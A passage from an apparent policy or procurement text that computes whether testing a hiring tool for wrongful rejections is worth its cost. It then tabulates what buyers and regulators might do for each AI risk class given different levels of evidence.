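The employer thinks there is a 20% chance that the tool on offer is the bad one. A check would detect a bad tool 80% of the time, and the employer would then buy a good one instead. If each wrongly rejected person loses €2,000 on average, the check is worth

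0.20 × 0.80 × 800 × €2,000 = €256,000

A small test is enough for an 80% chance of detection. If an examiner tries the tool on 55 randomly chosen qualified applicants and fails it for four or more wrong rejections, a tool with a 10% error rate will fail about 81% of the time. A tool with a 2% error rate will fail about 2% of the time, so false alarms hardly affect the calculation. The test can distinguish a good tool from a very bad one, but it cannot show that a tool meets the 5% limit for each of the four groups.

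Suppose the check costs €30,000, including the examiner's access to the tool and the recruiters' time. The table shows how far each input would have to fall, with the others unchanged, before the check cost more than it was worth.

| Input | Starting value | Break-even value |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the tool is the bad one | 20% | 2.3% |
| Chance that the check detects a bad tool | 80% | 9.4% |
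| Difference between the error rates | 8 percentage points | 0.94 percentage points |
| Qualified applicants | 10,000 | 1,172 |
| Loss per wrongly rejected person | €2,000 | €234 |

Any one of these estimates could be badly wrong and the check would still be worth its cost, but several moderate errors together could change that. For example, with a 10% chance of a bad tool, a 60% chance of detection, 2,000 qualified applicants and a loss of €1,000 each, the check is worth only €9,600.

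The risk class helps with only one of the five inputs, the loss per person, because it indicates that rejection from a job is serious. The other four depend on the tools, the test and the employer.

The calculation also counts losses that the employer does not bear. If losing a qualified applicant costs the employer €100, because other applicants are waiting, the check is worth €12,800 to the employer and €256,000 to everyone combined. An employer that considers only its own interests will skip it. This is a strong argument for a legal duty to test high-risk systems, and that duty needs a risk class to determine whom it covers.

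Small employers have a similar problem. An employer with 500 qualified applicants gains too little from a €30,000 check to justify it, even if it cares about every applicant's loss. But 20 such employers could share the cost, for example through a published test report or a certificate, provided they use the same version of the tool for similar jobs.

A check is useful only if its result could change the decision. An employer that may not legally use emotion recognition on its staff has no reason to test how accurate it is, because the system's risk class is enough to rule it out.

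### Combining the class with the evidence

In the table below, "little evidence" means the buyer has only the seller's claims and the risk class. The middle column applies when the provider has tested the current version and disclosed its methods and results. The last column applies when independent tests under conditions like the buyer's have given favourable results and monitoring continues.

| Class | Little evidence | The provider's own tests | Independent tests and monitoring |
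|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited practice | **Buyer:** do not use it. **Regulator:** stop it. | The same, because good results do not make it legal. | The same. |
| High-risk system | **Buyer:** a mistake could seriously harm people, and nothing shows how often it happens. Do not rely on the system. **Regulator:** examine it early. | **Buyer:** the system deserves a trial on your own cases, with people checking its decisions. **Regulator:** repeat some of the tests and question the pass mark. | **Buyer:** you can rely on the system for the tested use, and should keep checking a sample of rejections. **Regulator:** turn to other systems until this one or its use changes. |
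| General-purpose model with dangerous abilities | **Buyer:** the class does not show whether the answers are accurate. **Regulator:** demand tests of the safeguards before release. | **Buyer:** test the model on your own task and limit what it can do by itself. **Regulator:** have outsiders attack the safeguards. | **Buyer:** use the model for the tested tasks, within those limits. **Regulator:** allow the release, but require incident reports and new tests after updates. |
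| Minimal-risk system with very many users | **Buyer:** use it where a mistake would cost you little. **Regulator:** do not assume that the total harm is small. Ask for data on errors. | **Buyer:** rely on it for everyday purposes. **Regulator:** spot-check rare errors that could be costly. | **Buyer:** rely on it for the tested purposes. **Regulator:** watch for faulty updates. |
| Minimal-risk system with few users and a tolerable worst case | **Buyer:** try it and see. **Regulator:** leave it alone. | **Buyer:** use the results to choose between products. **Regulator:** leave it alone. | **Both:** this is more evidence than the decision needs. |
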